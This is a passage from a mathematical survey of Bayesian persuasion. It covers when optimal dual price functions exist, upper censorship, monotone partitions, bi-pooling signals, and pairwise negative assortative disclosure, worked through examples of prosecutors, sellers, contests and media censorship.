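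The water company's best payoff is too steep for optimal prices to exist. Suppose a new prior moves all the probability between 0 and ε to the state 0. This moves an amount ε over an average distance of ε/2, so d = ε²/2. Under the new prior, with probability ε, the company can reveal that the water is clean. Its best payoff therefore rises from 0 to ε = √(2d), and the slope of √(2d) is infinite at d = 0.

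### Why a Lipschitz payoff is enough

Bounded steepness is hard to check because it is a condition on the sender's optimal payoff, not on the payoff given in the problem. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that it holds at every prior if the sender's payoff is Lipschitz in the posterior. In mean persuasion, it is enough for v(x) to be Lipschitz in x, because the means of two posteriors are no farther apart than the posteriors themselves.

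We can adapt the best signal for a nearby prior to the actual one. Suppose the nearby prior puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, so the prosecutor's posteriors are 0 and 0.5, and the actual prior is 0.25. Going from 0.3 to 0.25 amounts to turning one guilty defendant in six into an innocent one, so we apply the same conversion within each posterior. The posterior 0 stays where it is, and 0.5 becomes 5/12. Since this second posterior occurs with probability 0.6, the new average is 0.6 × 5/12 = 0.25. Subtracting 0.05 from both posteriors would give the same average but make one of them negative. The conversion moves the posteriors by 0.05 on average, exactly as far as the prior moved.

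Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that such a conversion is possible for any two priors, using the cheapest transport plan between them. If the payoff is Lipschitz with constant L, the adapted signal earns at most L d(F, F′) less than the original did. So the best payoff at the nearby prior cannot exceed the best payoff at the actual one by more than that, and its steepness is bounded. The prosecutor's payoff isn't Lipschitz, and the argument breaks down there. At a posterior of 5/12 the judge acquits, so the adapted signal never gets a conviction. (With two states, optimal prices exist anyway.)

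When optimal prices exist, some familiar sufficient conditions are also necessary. Suppose the payoff is Lipschitz and the prior covers every state. Then full disclosure is optimal exactly when no posterior gives the sender more than she would get, on average, by revealing the states in it. Disclosing nothing is optimal exactly when some prices cover the payoff at every posterior and equal it at the prior. In the permit example, disclosing nothing is optimal, but no Lipschitz prices meet this condition.

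The Lipschitz condition also covers payoffs that depend on the state, such as the straddle's |x − ω|. The average of |x − ω| under a posterior changes by at most 2d when the posterior moves by d, so optimal prices exist for every prior on a bounded interval when G is free. With G fixed, the block example had no optimal prices for the same payoff. Kolotilin and colleagues show in the same way that optimal prices exist for receivers whose best action need not be the posterior mean. They assume smooth payoffs, which make the sender's payoff Lipschitz in the posterior, and they need no condition on irreducible intervals.

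Freeing G makes it easier to guarantee optimal prices. When G is fixed, a trader can buy later calls and sell earlier ones at a barrier for no net cost, so the positions can grow without limit. When G is free, there are no earlier calls to sell, so the trader has to pay for every bend in p.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks because the two literatures define price functions differently. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi allow any measurable p, and for a single irreducible interval they find optimal prices even for rewards that are far from Lipschitz. If we allowed such prices in persuasion, the permit example would also have a solution, with p equal to 1 at ω = 0 and to 0 everywhere else. Dworczak and Kolotilin's 2019 draft allowed any continuous price function. With v(x) = −√x and a uniform prior, for example, full disclosure is best and −√ω is an optimal continuous price function,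 but it is infinitely steep at 0 and therefore not Lipschitz. They switched to Lipschitz prices because they could find no economic application that needed the extra generality.

### From prices on states to prices on means

In mean persuasion with a single number as the state, optimal prices can exist without a Lipschitz payoff. They exist for the buyer, whose payoff jumps at 0.7. A jump inside the range does no harm because the price functions are convex. Take a sequence of convex functions above v whose averages fall towards the lowest bound. If one of them were very high at some point between the lowest and highest states, it would stay at least that high all the way to one end, and its average would be large. The functions and their slopes are therefore bounded on any closed interval strictly between the lowest and highest states, so a subsequence converges to a convex function that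 is still above v. The slope can grow without limit only at the lowest or highest state, as it does for the water company.

Dizdar and Kováč published a duality theorem for this case in 2020, and Dworczak and Kolotilin describe its condition as the most permissive one known for a single moment. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) applies the theorem outside persuasion, to a buyer who chooses what to learn about a seller's products. The buyer's choice is optimal exactly when some price function is never below the buyer's payoff, net of the cost of learning, and equals it at every posterior mean that arises.

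With several moments, continuous prices on states no longer guarantee continuous prices on means. In their 2019 draft, Dworczak and Kolotilin set the price of each mean to the lowest average price of any mixture of states with that mean. They assumed that this preserves continuity, but an example with three moments shows that the resulting price can jump.

Suppose the states are the points of a circle of radius 1 in a horizontal plane, plus two extra points, one unit above and one unit below a point A on the circle. Let the price be 1 on the circle and 0 at the extra points. These prices are Lipschitz because the extra points are at least one unit from the circle. An equal mixture of the extra points has mean A and costs 0. Any other point B on the circle is not the mean of any mixture of other states, so its lowest-cost price is 1, however close B is to A. The lowest-cost price therefore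 drops from 1 to 0 at A.

Dworczak and Kolotilin show that this cannot happen if the states include the whole boundary of the set of possible means. On the line they always do, since the boundary is just the lowest and highest states. For the general case, they prove that if v is Lipschitz with constant L, then through each point (x, v(x)) there is a plane with slope at most L that never rises above the lowest-cost price. Taking the highest of these planes at each mean gives a convex price function that has slope at most L and agrees with the optimal prices on the states. If v is not Lipschitz, there may be no continuous convex function that extends the optimal prices from states to means, which helps explain why their conditions on v are stronger than those for the line.

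## What should the sender reveal when only the posterior mean matters?

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the sender's payoff is v(x) when the receiver's posterior mean is x. A signal is optimal if there is a convex price function p̄ that is never below v, is linear wherever the signal pools states, and equals v at every posterior mean the signal induces. So the shape of v often shows what kind of signal to look for.

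### Convex and concave payoffs

If v is convex, it can serve as its own price function. Its average under the prior is the sender's payoff from full disclosure, so full disclosure is optimal for every prior. If v is concave, some straight line touches v at the prior mean and is nowhere below it. The line is convex, so it can serve as the price function. Its average under the prior is its height at the prior mean, which is the sender's payoff from revealing nothing, so no disclosure is optimal for every prior.

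Full disclosure is optimal for every prior only if v is convex, and no disclosure is optimal for every prior only if v is concave. If v is not convex, there are two states a and b such that v rises above the chord between them at some point y. A sender whose prior puts all its weight on a and b, with mean y, does better by revealing nothing than by revealing everything. If v is not concave, it falls below some chord, and the same kind of prior makes full disclosure strictly better than no disclosure. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for smooth payoffs and priors that have a positive density everywhere. The two-state argument extends to such priors because spreading a little probability over the other states doesn't reverse a strict ranking.

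For a fixed prior that covers the whole interval and a continuous v, full disclosure is optimal only if v is convex, because wherever v rises above a chord, the sender gains by pooling a few states near one end of the chord with a few near the other. No disclosure is optimal if some straight line touches v at the prior mean and is nowhere below v, even if v isn't concave. The prosecutor's payoff isn't concave, for example, but such a line exists when the prior is 0.5 or more, so the prosecutor needs no investigation.

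### Revealing low states and pooling high ones

Many payoffs are neither convex nor concave. For example, suppose a seller knows the value of a product but not the buyer's outside option r. The buyer accepts when the posterior mean is at least r, so v(x) is the probability that r is at most x. If the density of r rises to a single peak and then falls, v is convex up to the peak and concave after it, a shape economists call S-shaped.

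If the seller knew r, the best signal would pool the top states until their average fell to r, as with the buyer whose outside option was worth 0.7. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that this holds for any prior. A seller who doesn't know r cannot choose the ideal pool for every buyer. But Kolotilin et al. prove that if v is S-shaped, a single pool at the top is still optimal. The seller reveals every state below a cutoff c and pools the rest at their mean m, a signal known as upper censorship.

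To find the cutoff, suppose the seller raises it slightly, so that the lowest states in the pool are now revealed. For each unit of probability removed from the pool, the seller loses v(m) − v(c) on the states that leave. The mean of the remaining pool rises, which is worth v′(m)(m − c). At the best cutoff the loss equals the gain, so

v(c) = v(m) + v′(m)(c − m).

So the tangent to v at m meets the graph of v again at c. If the loss exceeds the gain even at c = 0, the seller should reveal nothing.

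The same tangent gives the price function p̄, which equals v below c and the tangent above c. This function is convex because v is convex up to c and the tangent is at least as steep as v at c. It is also never below v. Since p̄ is linear across the pool and equals v at m, its average equals the payoff from censorship. Kolotilin and colleagues interpret p̄ as the payoff of a risk-loving third party. Such a party would choose full disclosure and earn what the sender earns from censorship.

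For example, if the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and r is the average of two independent draws from the same distribution, then v(x) is 2x² up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − x)² after that. The pool's mean is m = (1 + c)/2, and solving the equation gives c = (3 − √2)/7 ≈ 0.23 and m ≈ 0.61. The seller announces the product's exact value if it is below 0.23 and otherwise says only that it is above 0.23. The product sells with probability 0.55, compared with 0.5 under either full disclosure or no disclosure.

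If every outside option were lower by 0.1, the cutoff would fall to about 0.07. Buyers would be easier to convince, so the seller could put more low values into the pool. Kolotilin and his co-authors prove that, for any S-shaped payoff, the sender reveals less when outside options fall or when the sender becomes more risk-averse. They also prove a converse to the censorship theorem. If v isn't S-shaped, there is a prior for which upper censorship isn't optimal. Such a v switches from concave to convex on some interval, and a sender whose prior is concentrated there should pool the low states and reveal the high ones.

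### When a partition into intervals is enough

Upper censorship is a monotone partition, a signal in which the sender divides the states into intervals and single points and reveals only which of them contains the state. Higher states never get lower messages, and the sender never randomises.

Some payoffs need a signal other than a partition into intervals. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender gets 1 if the posterior mean is exactly 0.3 or 0.7, and 0 otherwise. An interval pooled at either value must be centred there. The centres are 0.4 apart, so the half-lengths of the two intervals can add up to at most 0.4. The intervals therefore cover at most 0.8 of the states, and the best partition into intervals earns 0.8. One such partition pools the states from 0.1 to 0.5 and those from 0.5 to 0.9, and reveals the rest.

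The sender can earn 1 with a message that names the half containing the state and is correct with probability 0.9. After the message "lower half", the expected state is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3, and after "upper half" it is 0.7. The constant function 1 is convex, is at least v everywhere and has an average of 1, so no signal can earn more than 1.

The partition falls short because the price function, a single straight line, touches v at two separate points. Dworczak and Martini (2019) base a general condition, affine-closedness, on this in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*. It essentially rules out any interval on which a straight line stays on or above v and touches it at two interior points but not everywhere between them. If v is affine-closed, then for every continuous prior some monotone partition is optimal; otherwise, there is a prior for which no monotone partition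 is optimal.

A smooth payoff meets the condition if it has no M-shaped region, where it is concave, then convex, then concave again. Convex, concave and S-shaped payoffs therefore all meet it. Some M-shaped payoffs do too. For example, if the slope of v falls from 5 to 4, rises to 10 and then falls to 9, no line can be tangent to both concave parts, because they have no slope in common.

For a particular prior, a partition can be optimal even when the condition fails. Suppose the sender with the uniform prior gets 1 at posterior means of 0.2 and 0.8 instead. The constant line at 1 still touches v twice, but a signal can produce a posterior mean of 0.2 with probability at most 0.4, since the lowest 0.4 of states average 0.2. The same limit applies at 0.8. So no signal gives the sender more than 0.8, and a partition that separately pools the states below 0.4 and those above 0.6 achieves this.

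### At most two posterior means in each interval

The signal that names the correct half with probability 0.9 uses two posterior means in one interval. In *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) prove that some optimal signal reveals certain states, divides the others into intervals and induces at most two posterior means within each interval. They assume that the prior covers the interval of states and gives no single state positive probability, and that v takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack proved the same result independently in 2021.

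When the payoff is v(x), some optimal G is an extreme point, meaning it isn't a mixture of two other feasible distributions. So it is enough to show that an extreme G has at most two means in any irreducible interval, where the gap between the integrals of F and G is positive inside and zero at both ends.

Suppose G puts positive probability on three means x₁ < x₂ < x₃ in such an interval. Moving a small probability ε from x₂ to x₁ and x₃, split so that the overall mean does not change, gives a distribution G₁. Moving the same amounts from x₁ and x₃ to x₂ instead gives G₂. Both changes affect the gap only between x₁ and x₃, where it has a positive minimum, so for small ε the gap stays positive and G₁ and G₂ are feasible. Since G is their average, it is not an extreme point. If G spreads its mass continuously, the same argument works with three short intervals.

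With only two means in each interval, G cannot be the average of two different feasible distributions. If G were the average of two feasible distributions, their gaps would average to zero at the ends of each interval, and since neither gap can be negative, both would be zero there. Both distributions would therefore have the same total probability and the same mean as G in each interval. They could use only the two points that G uses, and the mean determines how the probability is divided between two points, so both would equal G.

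In the example with the uniform prior, a signal that induces posterior means 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 is an even mixture of no disclosure and the signal that names the correct half with probability 0.9. Those two signals give the sender 0 and 1, so the mixture gives 1/2. In any mixture of two signals, at least one of them gives the sender at least as much as the mixture does.

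The sender can induce exactly two posterior means, z₁ < z₂, only if the prior is spread out enough. With a uniform prior on an interval of length L, the two means must lie on opposite sides of the midpoint and be at most L/2 apart. On [0, 1], let w be the probability of z₁. Then z₁ is at least w/2 and z₂ is at most (1 + w)/2, so they differ by at most 1/2. For example, the sender can induce the means 0.3 and 0.7, but not 0.2 and 0.8.

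A bi-pooling distribution usually has several signals behind it. The following three all induce 0.3 and 0.7 with equal probability.

| signal | random? | do higher states always get higher messages? |
|---|---|---|
| name the correct half with probability 0.9 | yes | only on average |
| below 0.6, send 0.3 with probability 5/6 and 0.7 otherwise; above 0.6, always send 0.7 | yes | only on average |
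| send 0.3 for states between 0.05 and 0.55, and 0.7 for all others | no | no |

Arieli and colleagues show that every bi-pooling distribution has both a random version, in which higher states are likelier to get the higher message, and a deterministic version, in which one interval is nested inside another. The sender can therefore avoid randomising or avoid favouring lower states, but sometimes cannot do both. A monotone partition leaves no such choice. Sorokin (2026) notes in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* that, if the prior has a density, G and F have exactly one martingale coupling only when G comes from a monotone partition.

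The class of bi-pooling distributions cannot be made smaller, because each one is the unique optimum for some continuous payoff v. To construct v, Arieli and his co-authors start with a convex function that is linear on each pooled interval and strictly convex elsewhere, then choose v to touch it only at the posterior means in the distribution's support.

The theorem also shortens the search for prices, because every optimal price function consists of three kinds of pieces. The price p̄ equals v where the sender reveals the state. It is a line that touches v at the pooled mean where the sender pools an interval at one mean, and a line that touches v at two feasible means on a bi-pooled interval. A typical payoff has many tangents but few lines that touch it twice, so those lines are worth checking first. Arieli and his co-authors give an example with a uniform prior and a payoff that has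 seven alternating convex and concave stretches. Only three lines touch this payoff twice, and the distance condition rules out two of them. The best signal bi-pools an interval at the bottom using the third line, pools the next interval at a single mean and reveals the states above it.

In several dimensions, the number of means that a pooling region may need grows with its dimension.

### Senders who must use a monotone partition

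A bank regulator may be unable to randomise stress-test scores or give a weaker bank a better score than a stronger one, and students might see a grading policy that did either as unfair. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) finds the best signal for a sender who must use a monotone partition, which rules out both. This restricted problem isn't a linear programme, because a random mixture of two partitions is generally not a partition, so neither prices nor extreme points give the answer directly. The paper instead compares signals and shows that, for every partition outside a small class, some partition inside it gives the sender a higher payoff.

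For a continuous state and an M-shaped payoff, the best monotone partition either reveals nothing or pools the low states, pools the high states and reveals any in between. If it reveals some middle states, each pool satisfies the same tangent condition as in upper censorship. The price function then equals the tangent on each pool and v in between, so the partition is optimal among all signals.

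If the prior puts more weight on extreme states, the two pools grow until they meet at a cutoff, where their tangents cross. If the tangent on the right is steeper, the two lines form a convex price function, and the partition is still optimal among all signals. If it is flatter, the lines form a concave kink, which a convex price function cannot have. The best unrestricted signal is then a bi-pooling signal, supported by a single line that lies on or above v and touches it at the signal's two means. Every monotone partition gives the sender a strictly lower payoff.

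Kolotilin and colleagues apply these results to a government that censors the media. Each outlet endorses the government if the government's quality meets the outlet's standard. The permitted outlets together tell citizens which interval contains the government's quality, so choosing which outlets to censor amounts to choosing a monotone partition. If the distribution of citizens' standards has a single peak, the government censors every outlet whose standard is above some cutoff. In a polarised society, where few citizens have moderate standards, it may censor every outlet or permit only a single moderate outlet.

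A simpler version with jumps in the payoff shows the same pattern. Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1. Half the citizens support the government if they expect its quality to be at least 0.3, and the other half if they expect it to be at least 0.7.

| policy | average support |
|---|---|
| permit every outlet | 0.50 |
| censor every outlet | 0.50 |
| permit only the outlet with standard 0.6 | 0.70 |
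| permit that outlet, but force it to endorse one time in six | 0.75 |

If only the outlet with standard 0.6 may broadcast, expected quality is 0.3 without its endorsement and 0.8 with it. The government keeps its easier supporters in both cases and wins over the sceptical half 40 percent of the time. No other censorship policy does better. But the sceptical half requires less than 0.8. Forcing some endorsements lowers expected quality with an endorsement to 0.7, makes endorsements more frequent and leaves expected quality without one at 0.3. The price function 1/8 + 5ω/4 equals the payoff at both 0.3 and 0.7 and is nowhere below it. Its average is 0.75, which the policy with forced endorsements attains, so no signal does better.

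With finitely many states, restricting the sender to monotone partitions can lower the sender's payoff even when that payoff is S-shaped, because the cutoff may fall on a state with positive probability. The best unrestricted signal then randomises at that state. Kolotilin and his co-authors prove that the best monotone partition has the same cutoff state, but must either reveal it or pool it completely. The effect is the same for the prosecutor, whose payoff has a jump. The optimal test randomises over innocent defendants and convicts 60 percent of all defendants. A prosecutor who can't randomise must either reveal every innocent defendant, for a conviction rate of 30 percent, or reveal nothing and get no convictions.

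A deterministic rule can do almost as well as the best random signal if it doesn't have to be monotone. Suppose the state is 0 with probability 0.3, 0.01 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts when the expected state is at least 0.5. The prosecutor can pool the states 0 and 1 and reveal 0.01, which gives a conviction rate of 0.6. The best random signal gives about 0.606, and the best monotone partition gives 0.3. But under the pooling rule, the judge convicts defendants with state 0 and acquits those with state 0.01.

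The November 2026 version of *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) studies payoffs that satisfy a geometric condition, the crater property. These include the S-shaped payoffs and some others. If such a payoff has a unique optimal distribution of posterior means, and the prior has no atoms and covers an interval, that distribution comes from a monotone partition. Curello and Sinander also define a coarse sense in which one payoff is more convex than another. The crater property is necessary and sufficient for a shift to a more convex payoff, in this sense, to lead the sender to reveal more, whatever the prior. For other payoffs, they can guarantee only that the sender does not switch to a strictly less informative signal.

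Upper censorship also appears when receivers already have some information. Sorokin studies a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder initially knows only which interval contains their valuation, and the seller chooses what else to tell them. In an optimal rule that treats all bidders alike, the seller reveals the low valuations within each interval and pools the high ones.

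## What should the sender reveal when the payoff also depends on the true state?

A sender with payoff v(x) only needs to choose G, the distribution of the posterior mean x, but a sender with payoff V(x, ω) must also choose which states lead to each posterior mean. For a given G, Beiglböck and Juillet find the best such choice for a large class of payoffs. Their solution, the left-curtain coupling, also describes the best signals when the sender chooses G.

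### The left-curtain coupling

If G has finitely many points, taking them from left to right in the sliding-window construction gives the left-curtain coupling. For a general G, Beiglböck and Juillet replace the window with a shadow. A martingale could carry the part of G at or below x to many different portions of F, and the shadow is the least spread out of these in convex order. For every x, the left-curtain coupling sends the part of G at or below x to its shadow. These assignments are consistent because the shadow only gains mass as x increases. The name comes from the image of a curtain closing from the left.

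For example, let G and F be normal distributions with the same mean, where F has the larger variance. Their densities cross at two points. The mass of G to the left of the lower crossing stays where it is. Each x to the right of that crossing splits between a lower state, which falls as x rises, and an upper state, which rises with x.

Beiglböck and Juillet prove that only one martingale coupling of G and F avoids the following pattern, and that it is the left-curtain coupling. In the pattern, x goes to two states a and b, while a higher point x′ goes to a state c that lies between them. We can undo the pattern by swapping mass. Write c = λb + (1 − λ)a. Move a small mass from x to x′, a share λ of it at b and the rest at a, and move an equal mass at c from x′ to x. The two batches have the same size and the same average state, so the marginals and the martingale condition still hold. Per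 unit of mass, the reward changes by

λD(b) + (1 − λ)D(a) − D(c), where D(ω) = V(x′, ω) − V(x, ω).

This is positive if D is strictly convex. Let Vₓ be the derivative of V with respect to x. If Vₓ is strictly convex in ω, then D is strictly convex for every x < x′, no optimal coupling contains the pattern, and the left-curtain coupling is the unique optimum. Beiglböck and Juillet prove this for rewards that depend only on ω − x and for some products of a function of x and a function of ω. Later papers extend the result to every smooth reward that satisfies this condition. If Vₓ is strictly concave in ω, the mirror-image coupling, which works from right to left, is optimal instead.

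In the three-point example with G fixed at −1 and 1, the reward is xω², so Vₓ = ω², which is strictly convex. Whenever t is positive, some mass goes from −1 to both −2 and 2, and some goes from 1 to 0. We can move mass ε at each of the states −2 and 2 from x = −1 to x = 1, and mass 2ε at state 0 from x = 1 to x = −1. The reward is zero at state 0, so the total changes only through the other two states and rises by 2ε × 4 × 2 = 16ε. Repeating this until t = 0 gives the left-curtain coupling, which has the highest reward, 2/3. The fourth power (ω − x)⁴ doesn't meet this convexity condition, and in this example it has the same average, 23/3, under every coupling.

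### Receivers who do not act on the mean

The swap changes neither the posterior means nor their probabilities, so a sender who is free to choose G can make it too. Before using it, we can drop the assumption that the receiver acts on the mean. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues let x be the receiver's action and u(x, ω) the receiver's marginal gain from a higher action in state ω. They assume that the receiver's expected payoff has a single peak in x for every belief. The receiver therefore stops at the action where the marginal gain averages zero, and the martingale condition becomes

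E[u(x, ω) | x] = 0.

For the politician who minimises squared distance, u is proportional to ω − x, and the condition is the same as before. If u is 1/2 when ω is at least x and −1/2 otherwise, the receiver chooses the median state. This u is discontinuous, so it fits the smooth theory only as a limit. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that some function u describes any receiver whose action varies continuously with the belief, provided that mixing two beliefs with different actions always leads to an action strictly between them.

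The dual changes in the same way. It is to

minimise E[p(ω)], subject to p(ω) ≥ V(x, ω) + q(x)u(x, ω) for every x and ω.

The proof of weak duality carries over word for word, and optimal prices exist because the payoffs are smooth. The prices also restrict which states can share a message. By complementary slackness, an optimal signal leads to action x in state ω only if x maximises the right-hand side for that ω. Its derivative with respect to x must then be zero:

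Vₓ(x, ω) + q(x)uₓ(x, ω) + q′(x)u(x, ω) = 0 for every state ω pooled at x.

Averaging this over the pooled states removes the last term and gives q(x) = −E[Vₓ | x] / E[uₓ | x]. So q(x), the value of a small push to the receiver's incentives, is the sender's average gain from a higher action times the rate at which the push raises the action.

For a receiver who acts on the mean, uₓ = −1 and the condition becomes

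Vₓ(x, ω) = q(x) − q′(x)(ω − x).

The right-hand side is a straight line in ω, so the sender should pool states at x only where the graph of Vₓ(x, ·) meets that line. If Vₓ is strictly convex in ω, its graph meets any line at most twice, so each message in an optimal signal pools at most two states.

### Why pairs of states are enough

If the receiver's expected payoff has a single peak, the sender never needs a message that pools more than two states. For instance, a message that leaves −2, 0 and 2 equally likely has mean 0. The sender can replace it with two messages, one sent when the state is −2 or 2 and the other when it is 0. The receiver learns more but takes the same action because both messages also have mean 0.

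The beliefs that lead to action x are those that satisfy one linear equation, E[u(x, ω)] = 0, so they form a flat slice through the set of all beliefs. Each corner of this slice puts weight on at most two states, and every belief in the slice is a mixture of corners. The sender can therefore split any message into messages with one or two states each and keep the action at x.

Once the sender has split a message, the sender can usually improve on it. Take V = xω² again, and suppose the sender uses the two messages above for states −2, 0 and 2. The payoff is 0. Now suppose the sender moves a small mass ε of state −2 from the first message to the second. The mean of the first message rises to about 3ε, and since that message carries mass 2/3 with ω² = 4, its payoff rises to about 8ε. The mean of the second message falls to about −6ε, but that message is almost entirely state 0, so the loss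 is negligible.

Kolotilin and colleagues give a condition under which some such transfer always benefits the sender. For any action x and any three states, some calling for a lower action and some for a higher one, their twist condition requires that the three-by-three matrix whose rows are the values of Vₓ, u and uₓ in those states have a nonzero determinant. The condition implies that every optimal signal pools at most two states per message. For a receiver who acts on the mean, it means that the three points (ω, Vₓ(x, ω)) never lie on a line. Mean persuasion always violates it, because there Vₓ equals v′(x) in every state and the points lie on a horizontal line. That is why upper censorship can pool a whole interval without loss.

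With three or more states, revealing nothing is almost never optimal, because three arbitrary values of Vₓ satisfy the first-order condition only by coincidence. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that this holds even if the sender and receiver have directly opposed preferences over actions.

Their example of three castles shows that the single peak matters. The sender rules three castles, one of which is undefended, and the receiver considers each equally likely to be that one. The receiver can attack two castles and wins if the undefended one is among them. If the sender says nothing, the receiver wins with probability 2/3. If every message rules out at least one castle, the receiver can attack the others and always win.

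The splitting argument fails because the receiver's choice no longer depends on a single equation. Attacking castles A and B is best when C is no more likely to be undefended than either A or B, which gives two inequalities. The belief that all three are equally likely to be undefended is a corner of the set these inequalities define, so the sender cannot split it without changing where the receiver attacks.

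### Extreme states and high actions

Kolotilin and colleagues call a signal single-dipped if, whenever it pools two states, no state between them leads to a higher action. The action can therefore fall and then rise again as the state increases from the lower pooled state to the higher one. A signal is single-peaked if no state between two pooled states leads to a lower action.

Single-dipped signals avoid the same pattern as the left-curtain coupling. If the receiver acts on the mean and Vₓ is strictly convex in ω, a sender whose signal contains this pattern can gain by the same swap, which moves the two outer states to the higher action and the middle state to the lower one while keeping the mean of each message fixed. Every optimal signal is therefore single-dipped and is the left-curtain coupling of the prior with its own G, so only G remains to be found.

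In the labour market, Vₓ is how much better colleagues raise a worker's output. If that gain is a convex function of the worker's own ability, firms whose workers vary more in ability should also have higher average ability. If an option's payoff has the same convexity, its price is highest when riskier assets are also more expensive.

For other receivers, one swap usually cannot keep both messages' actions and probabilities unchanged. Kolotilin and colleagues use a more flexible test, looking for a transfer of the three masses that lowers neither the sender's payoff at the original actions nor the receiver's average marginal gain at either action. They assume the sender always prefers higher actions, which the receiver chooses when the marginal gain is higher. The sender is therefore better off if at least one of these three quantities rises.

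They prove that such a transfer exists for every forbidden pattern if two ratios rise with ω, one of them strictly:

uₓω(x, ω) / u_ω(x, ω) and Vₓω(x′, ω) / u_ω(x, ω), for all x ≤ x′,

where the subscripts mark derivatives. For a receiver who acts on the mean, the first ratio is zero and the second rises exactly when Vₓ is convex in ω. If the sender cares only about the action, the second ratio is zero. The first then requires u to become more convex in the state as the action rises.

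### Pairing from the outside in

Many signals are single-dipped. Full disclosure is, because it pools no states. Upper censorship is too, but only weakly, because it induces the same action for a whole interval of states. How much the sender should pool depends on the gain from pooling pairs of states. Since the sender never needs to pool more than two states at a time, full disclosure is optimal exactly when the sender cannot gain by pooling any two states, whatever the proportions.

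Suppose V = w(ω)x, where w(ω) is what the sender earns per unit of action in state ω. Pooling states ω₁ and ω₂ in proportions r and 1 − r changes the average payoff in the pool by

−r(1 − r)(w(ω₂) − w(ω₁))(ω₂ − ω₁).

If w increases with ω, pooling any two states lowers the sender's payoff, so the sender should reveal everything. If w decreases, pooling any two states raises it. When w is also strictly convex, the best signal must be single-dipped, which together with the gain from pooling determines its shape.

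Any two pooled pairs are either side by side or nested. If they partly overlapped, one state of each pair would lie between the two states of the other. The pair with the higher action would then give a middle state a higher action than the states on either side of it. Strict single-dippedness rules this out, and also rules out a tie. Inside any pair there are closer and closer pairs that shrink to a single revealed state, so two side-by-side pairs would leave two revealed states, and the sender would gain by pooling them. All the pairs are therefore nested, with the lowest state pooled with the highest, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on towards one revealed state in the middle. Kolotilin and colleagues call this negative assortative disclosure.

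The proof assumes that the prior covers the whole interval of states and uses the prices to handle messages of probability zero. For a receiver who acts on the mean, pooling two nearby states ω − δ and ω + δ in equal parts changes the sender's payoff by about −(δ²/2)(Vₓₓ + 2Vₓω), evaluated at x = ω. Kolotilin and colleagues show that if Vₓ is strictly convex in ω and Vₓₓ + 2Vₓω is never positive at x = ω, the sender wants to pool every pair of states, however far apart.

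This leaves the question of how much weight each state gets in its pair. Let ω₁(x) and ω₂(x) be the lower and upper states pooled at x, and let the prior have density f. As x rises a little, ω₁ moves down and ω₂ moves up. The mass that each sweeps over must balance around x:

(x − ω₁) f(ω₁)(−ω₁′) = (ω₂ − x) f(ω₂) ω₂′.

A second equation comes from the prices. The average of Vₓ over the pair is q(x), and the slope of the line through the two points (ω, Vₓ) is −q′(x). So the derivative of that average with respect to x must equal minus that slope:

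d/dx E[Vₓ | x] = −(Vₓ(x, ω₂) − Vₓ(x, ω₁)) / (ω₂ − ω₁).

The pair consists of the lowest and highest states at the highest x, and the two states coincide at the lowest x. If the prior has a density, the optimal signal is unique and solves these two equations.

### An example with an explicit solution

Kolotilin and colleagues solve the equations for V = x/ω when the receiver acts on the mean and log ω is uniform between −1 and 1. This payoff could describe a seller whose product is worth ω to buyers and earns a margin of 1/ω, so the products buyers value least have the highest margins. If buyers' outside options are uniform between 0 and e, sales are proportional to x, and expected profit is proportional to E[x/ω].

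Here w(ω) = 1/ω is strictly convex and decreasing, so negative assortative disclosure is optimal. Since log ω is symmetric around zero, the natural guess is to pool ω with 1/ω in equal parts, which gives x = (ω + 1/ω)/2. The average margin in this pair is also x, so E[x/ω] = E[x²].

| signal | E[x/ω] |
|---|---|
| reveal everything | 1 |
| reveal nothing | sinh(1)² ≈ 1.381 |
| pool ω with 1/ω | 1/2 + sinh(2)/4 ≈ 1.407 |

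To prove that the third signal is optimal, take q(x) = x and p(ω) = (ω + 1/ω)²/4. The slack in the dual constraint is

p(ω) − x/ω − x(ω − x) = (x − (ω + 1/ω)/2)²,

which is never negative. It is zero only at x = (ω + 1/ω)/2, so the prices allow each state only one posterior mean, and no other joint distribution of x and ω is optimal. The average of p under the prior is 1/2 + sinh(2)/4, the same as the payoff.

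Buyers can identify only the product worth 1. The best and worst products share a message with a mean of about 1.54, the highest of any message, and they sell the most. A seller who could only sort products into ranges of quality would do best to reveal nothing. Merging two ranges always raises profit in this example, because the lower range has the higher margin. Pairing products earns less than 2 percent more than revealing nothing, and about 41 percent more than full disclosure.

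A different receiver can reverse the answer for the same V. In Zhang and Zhou's contest model, two contestants spend effort to win a prize. Contestant A values the prize at 1, and only contestant B and the designer know B's value. The designer chooses what to tell A to raise total effort. If ω is one over the square root of B's value and x is the square root of A's effort, expected total effort is again E[x/ω], but u = ω − (1 + ω²)x now determines A's best response. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the designer should reveal everything if B's value never exceeds 1. If B's value is always between 1 and 3, the designer should pair the states so that middle states lead to the most effort from A. If it is always at least 3, the designer should pair them so that extreme states do.

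Pairing can also force the sender to randomise, even when the prior has a density. In another of their examples, the states run from −1 to 3, the sender cares only about the action, and pooling −y with 3y in equal parts leads to action y. If low states are common enough, there are too few high states to pair with all of them. The unique optimal signal then sometimes reveals each negative state and sometimes pools it with the state three times as far above zero. Mean persuasion with a continuous prior never requires randomisation, since a deterministic signal can induce every bi-pooling distribution.

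### Stress tests

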